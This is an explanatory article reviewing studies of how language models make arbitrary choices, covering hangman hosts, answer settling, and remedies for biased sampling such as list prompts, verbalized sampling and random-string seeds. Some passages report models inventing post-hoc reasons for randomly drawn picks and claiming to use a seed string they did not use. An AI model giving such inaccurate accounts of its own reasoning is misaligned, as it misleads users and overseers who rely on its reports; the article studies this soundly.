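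The table shows how often four open reasoning models from 2025 passed, out of 50 games in each condition. In one condition, the models saw only the public conversation. In the others, they also saw either their own earlier reasoning or a short private note that a separate step updated after each turn.

| Model | Public conversation only | With earlier reasoning | With a private note |
|---|---|---|---|
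| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

A host that said yes to each of the five words at random, with probability 0.2, would pass about 8% of the time, so the models that saw only the public conversation did about as well as guessing. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words, while GPT-OSS 20B tended to reject them all. These patterns match the sums above and below 1, respectively, in the number game.

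Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that such failures are unavoidable. Suppose the board shows `_ a _ e _`, which fits both "water" and "paper", and the user guesses P. The host should say no if the word is "water" and yes if it is "paper". A model that sees only the public conversation has the same probability of saying yes in both cases, so it can't be reliably right in both.

This proof applies only when the secret can vary between games, so it doesn't cover a host that always uses the same word. A model whose weights always led it to play "planet" could answer every guess correctly from the public conversation alone, without choosing a word in that game. GPT-OSS 120B did reveal "planet" most often, and GPT-OSS 20B "python", but these preferences were too weak to keep their answers consistent.

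The problem also matters outside games. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. When the four models had only the public conversation to work from, they passed the same test in 2% to 26% of sessions, so a student could be practising on a patient who has no particular illness.

### Choices written in hidden reasoning

A reasoning model can write down a choice where the user can't see it. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to host a game of hangman, and according to the summary of its reasoning, it chose "GALAXY". When the user asked whether there was an A, the model reasoned from the word "JUNGLE" and answered no. Gemini had chosen a word in advance but no longer had access to it because, as Baldelli and colleagues explain, chat services at the time discarded the reasoning after each reply. Services may handle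 this differently now.

This probably also explains why reasoning did not rescue models in the number game. The fixed acknowledgement gave o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 no chance to write down a number before the guess arrived. They did much better at a number trick in the same study, where all the reasoning could happen at the end. The user tells the model to think of four numbers and then gives a series of instructions for copying, moving and removing them. Finally, the model must name the last number left and one that it set aside earlier, which the trick guarantees are equal. DeepSeek-R1 gave matching numbers in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, whereas no model without written reasoning managed more than 26%. (A match doesn't prove that a model followed the steps, because answering 7 to both questions also counts. Two thirds of o1-mini's correct answers involved a 7.)

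If a model's hidden reasoning contains "I'll go with 7", the model has made a choice before its visible answer. But that 7 also came from a random draw, and before the draw the model had only a disposition to write it. A number in the reasoning also doesn't always determine the answer. In an example from Gu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro imagined a 3 and then answered 8.

### When does an answer settle?

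In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang and colleagues measured how early an answer becomes stable while a model is still writing. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required a few lines of working before the verdict. After each token, they computed

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text so far})$$

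The answer counts as settled at the first token where the eventual verdict leads by at least 2 (a probability of about 0.88) and never loses the lead afterwards. The researchers could not test this by letting the model finish from each point, because they used greedy decoding, which would always reproduce the same text and make every point look settled.

On the even-sum question, the answer settled an average of 17 tokens before the verdict, which came after about 43 tokens. Part of this lead comes from the format, which required the model to write the total and then "even" or "odd" before its verdict, so a reader could also have known the answer early. The median lead was only 10 tokens, roughly the distance from the total to the verdict.

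In a second task, the model had to say which of two sums was larger. It gave its verdict after about 37 tokens, but the answer had settled 31 tokens earlier, when the model had probably not yet written either sum. In eight cases where the model was wrong, the wrong answer had also settled early, on average about 19 tokens before the model stated it. The measure therefore tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that the later working was just for show.

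These questions have correct answers, and nobody seems to have applied the measure to arbitrary picks. A researcher could ask a reasoning model for a number from 1 to 10 and compute the probability of each of the ten answers after every token of its reasoning. If 7 had a probability of 0.9 from the first token onward, the rest of the reasoning would have made little difference. If the probabilities stayed nearly even until the model wrote "let's say 7", the model would have chosen at that point.

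### Reasons given after the pick

Models readily explain their picks. Shkolnikov asked a model why it had chosen an option that a random draw had selected, and the explanation changed to fit whichever option was drawn. In the control, the prompt stated a choice and gave the reason that the option was even-numbered. The models repeated that reason, so they could report a reason when the text contained one.

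Suppose a model gives the number 7 in one run of a conversation and 3 in another run of the same conversation. When asked why, it says in the first run that 7 feels random and in the second that 3 is a simple, balanced number. The runs were identical until the model sampled the number, so neither reason can explain why the answers differed.

"7 feels random" could still correctly explain why the model is more likely to answer 7, for instance if it learned the habit from people who say 7 to seem spontaneous. But the explanation is then a theory about the model's disposition and needs to be tested like any other, for example by changing the range of numbers, as Kubovy and Psotka did with people.

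If a model writes a reason before it picks a number, that reason could influence the pick, because it is already in the text when the model picks. A researcher could test this by deleting the reason, or replacing it with one that favours another number, and then having the model pick again many times.

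## How can an even choice be got from a model?

Some uses of a language model need an even choice, whatever causes the model to favour some options. A researcher who assigns patients to two treatments needs assignments that are unpredictable and do not depend on the patients. Test data for a program should include rare cases as well as common ones. A multiple-choice quiz should have its correct answers in each position about equally often, but Zhao and colleagues found that models fail to achieve this even when told to. An assistant that breaks ties between restaurants should not keep choosing the first one listed. Simulated survey respondents should vary as much as people do, though people's answers are seldom evenly spread.

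Some of these need an unpredictable order as well as an even count. The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails is even and would do for the quiz. But in the medical trial, a doctor who noticed the pattern could predict the next treatment and choose a patient to suit it.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature seems the obvious setting to change, but it is a poor remedy for a model that nearly always gives one answer. If the scores of the top two answers differ by $g$, the first is $e^{g/T}$ times as likely as the second at temperature $T$. To make the odds equal to $r$, the temperature must be

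$$T = \frac{g}{\ln r}$$

GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to produce the 70-30 split in Jang, Kim and Lee's *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. This figure comes from using a gap of 14.75 in this formula: $14.75 / \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 17.4$. At OpenAI's maximum temperature of 2, the first answer would still be about 1,600 times as likely as the second. No finite temperature would produce an even split, because $\ln r$ would be zero.

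Raising the temperature to 17 would not help much, even if a service allowed it, because temperature flattens the probabilities of all tokens, not just the two answers. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each score 40 below the top answer. At temperature 1, their combined probability is negligible. At 17.4, each is a tenth as likely as the top answer, so together they are 10,000 times as likely, and the reply will almost certainly be nonsense.

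The right temperature also varies by request. With other target distributions, the gap in GPT-4o ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. Stating the target can even widen the gap. Without the instruction to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, the gap between A and B was only 6.50.

### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with prompts. They tested ten prompts on GPT-4o, using the same five targets as in their comparison of base and tuned models: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70-30 coin and two uneven choices among five options. The table shows the average total variation distance (TV) from the target.

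| Prompt | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's past answers and how far they missed the target | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear earlier instructions | 0.48 |
| The same report, worded as being about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Explicit warning about the bias | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning that ends in an imagined draw | 0.43 |
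| A written sampling procedure | 0.48 |
| Request for a list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| Request for the probabilities, from which software then draws | 0.03 |

The first eight prompts ask for one draw per call, with 200 calls for each target. A model that always gave the most likely answer, or the same answer when several tied, would average 0.54, so most of these prompts barely improved on that. A perfect random source would average about 0.04 with 200 draws, so the last two prompts did about as well as possible.

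The list prompt scores well because the model constructs a list with the right proportions instead of drawing 20 times at random, much as it evens out the counts when it can see its earlier answers. For the even choice from 1 to 5, the 200 listed numbers matched the target exactly, which random draws would almost never do. The lists for each target were also in nearly the same order every time, with a rank correlation of at least 0.966. For the fair coin, GPT-4o mostly alternated heads and tails.

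Anyone who asks for a list and always takes the first item will therefore get a favourite again. A random source outside the model has to choose which position to take, and the list has to be long enough. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one item, the total variation distance from the target distribution was between 0.30 and 0.60 on the four targets they tried. With five items, it was at most 0.20.

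Newer models show the same contrast. In GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three others, the list prompt came within 0.05 of every target. The plain request missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and target.

### Why a sampling procedure fails

The written procedure in the table is a standard way to draw from any distribution. The model adds up the probabilities in order, picks a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and chooses the option whose range contains $u$. For a coin that gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, it should answer A if $u$ is below 0.7 and B otherwise.

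The procedure is correct, but the model has to invent $u$, and its invented numbers are no more random than its other picks. For the 70-30 coin, GPT-4o applied the rule correctly every time, but all its values of $u$ fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

Jang and colleagues attribute the failure to the invented number, but that explains only part of it. GPT-4o's answer matched its own $u$ in 37.5% of replies for the even choice from 1 to 5, and in 20% for one of the uneven choices. A truly random $u$ would not have been enough in those tasks, because the model often gave an answer that did not match the $u$ it had written.

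### Simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists use models in place of survey respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. They ask the model to answer as a person described in the prompt, and repeat this for many invented people, or personas. Jang and colleagues tested this with 100 personas and 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each persona had a stated race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and each question had a five-point answer scale.

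When GPT-4o answered Pew's survey questions as different personas, its answers had an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.46 from those people gave. When the researchers instead asked it once per question, without personas, for the distribution of the public's answers, the TV fell to 0.22. Personas modelled on the people who had answered each question did no better (0.48), so badly chosen personas do not explain the difference.

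In a repeat test, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 of 100 pairs of persona and question. This is a fault because a persona with six attributes stands for thousands of people who disagree with one another. It would not be a fault in a simulation of one individual, who would probably also repeat her answer.

Describing the distribution still leaves a large error, since a TV of 0.22 means that 22% of the answers would have to change. Pew publishes its results, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training, and a description could be less accurate for a population that nobody has surveyed. Describing the distribution still beat the personas on the 25 questions where it was least accurate, with a TV of 0.34 against 0.49.

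A description doesn't help someone who needs an answer from each simulated person, for instance to continue a conversation with them. For this, Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, varied the phrasing of the question and moved the persona to different places in the prompt. This reduced the TV from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect, and raising the temperature to 1.5 gave about 15% of the improvement. The method works only if the model's answers depend on how the question is presented, which is itself a weakness.

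### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality account of why models have favourites, turned the idea of asking for a distribution into a general method called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for several responses at once, typically five, each with a probability. A program then picks one, either in proportion to the stated probabilities or with equal chances. To get more unusual responses, the user can ask only for those with a probability below 0.10.

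The method follows from their account of training. If training favours the most typical reply, a request for one joke will keep producing the most typical joke, but a request for five jokes with their probabilities will produce a varied set, because a varied set is the most typical reply to that request.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, and collected 100 answers to each. With plain requests, GPT-4.1 gave on average 9% of the correct answers. Asking for a list of answers raised this to 61%, and asking for a list with probabilities raised it to 66%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 5%, 60% and 61%. Most of the gain therefore comes from asking for a list.

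*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. On simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers within 100 answers when asked for all of them, and 87% with verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, verbalized sampling was slightly ahead, at 94% to 92%. Asking for probabilities may matter more in creative writing. When people rated the variety of pairs of poems from 1 to 4, plain requests scored 1.90, lists 2.07 and verbalized sampling 2.39. For jokes, lists scored 2.93 and asking for probabilities added only 0.08.

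Verbalized sampling does not by itself give an even choice. The probabilities Claude Sonnet 4 gave for the US states were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, so a draw weighted by those probabilities would favour the states that people write about most. Drawing evenly from the model's list avoids this, but only for the options on the list. If a model offers the same five colours every time, each will get 20% of the picks and every other colour will get none.

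### A random string as a seed

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) presents a way to get a single answer per call that varies between calls, without outside help. The prompt tells the model to write a random-looking string of characters and then calculate its choice from the whole string. The model usually works out the calculation method itself. The simplest method is to add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum by the number of options and use the remainder to pick one.

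Suppose the model writes "k7Qz". The characters' ASCII codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. To simulate a fair coin, the model can divide this sum by 2. The remainder is 1, which could stand for tails. For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, the model can divide the sum by 10 and count remainders 0 to 2 as heads. Here the remainder is 5, so the answer is tails.

The calculation contains no randomness, which must come from the string. A model with a strong favourite number may still be unsure which character to write next, so the software's draws vary the string from call to call. Adding the codes then combines many slightly random draws into one that is nearly even. If each character independently has an odd code with probability 0.7, the probability that the sum of $n$ characters is odd differs from one half by

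$$\frac{1}{2}(2 \times 0.2)^n$$

This is 0.2 for one character but only 0.005 for five. In real strings, though, each character depends on the ones before it. Misaki and Akiba prove that a suitable calculation can still give a nearly even result if the string is long enough and no character is too predictable.

The study tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on choices with stated probabilities, with ten sets of 100 calls for each. The table shows the average TV for four of the models, first with a plain prompt and then with the string. In the last column, one of nine options should come up 36% of the time and the others 8% each.

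| Model | Fair coin | 30-70 coin | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.166, then 0.082 | 0.300, then 0.108 | 0.633, then 0.222 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.098, then 0.064 | 0.297, then 0.062 | 0.638, then 0.245 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.050, then 0.066 | 0.296, then 0.045 | 0.609, then 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.252, then 0.063 | 0.262, then 0.043 | 0.458, then 0.137 |
| Random number generator | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.128 |

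The last row shows how much error chance alone produces with 100 draws. The two models that reason at length, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, came close to that level. GPT-4o improved a great deal, but its error was still well above it.

QwQ-32B did slightly worse on the fair coin with the string, although the difference is small enough to be chance. Misaki and Akiba looked for a cause and found that 947 of 1,000 strings began with the digit 7. The repeated first digit did no harm when the model used the whole string, but in 50 replies the model used only the first character, and 43 of those replies were tails.

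The method also depends on the model doing arithmetic correctly. DeepSeek-R1 did best with strings of about 24 characters. Shorter strings contained too little randomness, and Misaki and Akiba attribute the poorer results with longer strings to arithmetic errors. When simulating a fair coin, the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B did worse with the string than without it. The model must write out its working, because otherwise its output may state that it used the string when it did not.

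*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) finds systematic biases in the characters of model-written strings and proposes comparing two strings instead of relying on one. This should help because, if two strings come independently from the same source, either is equally likely to come first alphabetically, however skewed the source is. But if a model writes both strings in one reply, they may not be independent, because the first is part of the input when the model generates the second.

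### External generators

For a choice from a known list, a random number generator is simpler and better than any of these prompts. One line of code can pick a number from 1 to 10, and the model only has to use the result. Medical trials in particular should use a generator to assign participants to groups.

A model that can run code can also call the generator itself. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models with this ability always used Python's function for random integers. They worry that the code usually set no seed, the starting value from which a generator computes its numbers. Omitting the seed is normally harmless, because Python then takes a fresh one from the operating system. A fixed seed would be worse, since every run of the same code would return the same number.

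Random number generators are less convenient when nobody has a list of the options. Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 open-ended requests, eight times each, and counted how many of the eight responses were clearly different. The average was 4.70 with a plain prompt, 5.72 when the model could call a random number tool, 6.00 when the prompt contained a random string from outside, and 6.19 when the model wrote its own string. The tool helped less than the strings partly because the model often called it incorrectly, for example with the wrong function name. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

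Models can use an outside generator to make random choices, just as people roll dice because they are poor at inventing random numbers. *Mutual Debiasing* objects that a model that needs a generator "has merely memorized the vocabulary of probability", which may be a fair criticism of the model's abilities but is no reason to avoid generators.

### What the remedies reveal about preferences

GPT-4o can list the numbers 1 to 5 in exactly equal proportions, yet it answers 3 in about 94% of calls when asked to pick one of them with equal probability. The skew therefore occurs even though the prompt asks for an even choice and the model can produce an even distribution. The same is probably true of its habit of answering 42 when asked for a number from 1 to 100. A model can give that answer nearly every time without misinterpreting the word "random" or predicting that a fair draw would favour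 42.

In a further test by Jang and colleagues, an instruction easily displaced GPT-4o's default. The model chose A over B in all 200 calls when given no target distribution, and did the same when told to answer A 70% of the time. When told to answer B 70% of the time, it chose B in all 200 calls. The model seems to treat the likelier option as the correct answer, and a preference for A would be unlikely to disappear so completely.

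An instruction to choose evenly does not favor any option, so something else must determine which one the model picks. The remedies do not show what that is, because a random string or a random number generator would produce the same even results whether it had overridden a preference or a habit.

The remedies make a better test possible. The test needs a model that can choose evenly when told to, and some models nearly can when they use a string. A researcher could explain the string method to such a model, offer it pairs of digits and pairs of tasks, and tell it to use the string only if it has no preference. If the model used the string for the digits but chose a task without it, and chose the same task after rewording and reordering, it would be treating the two choices differently. It could still be imitating people, who also tend to care more about their work than about digits. No one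 seems to have tried this test.
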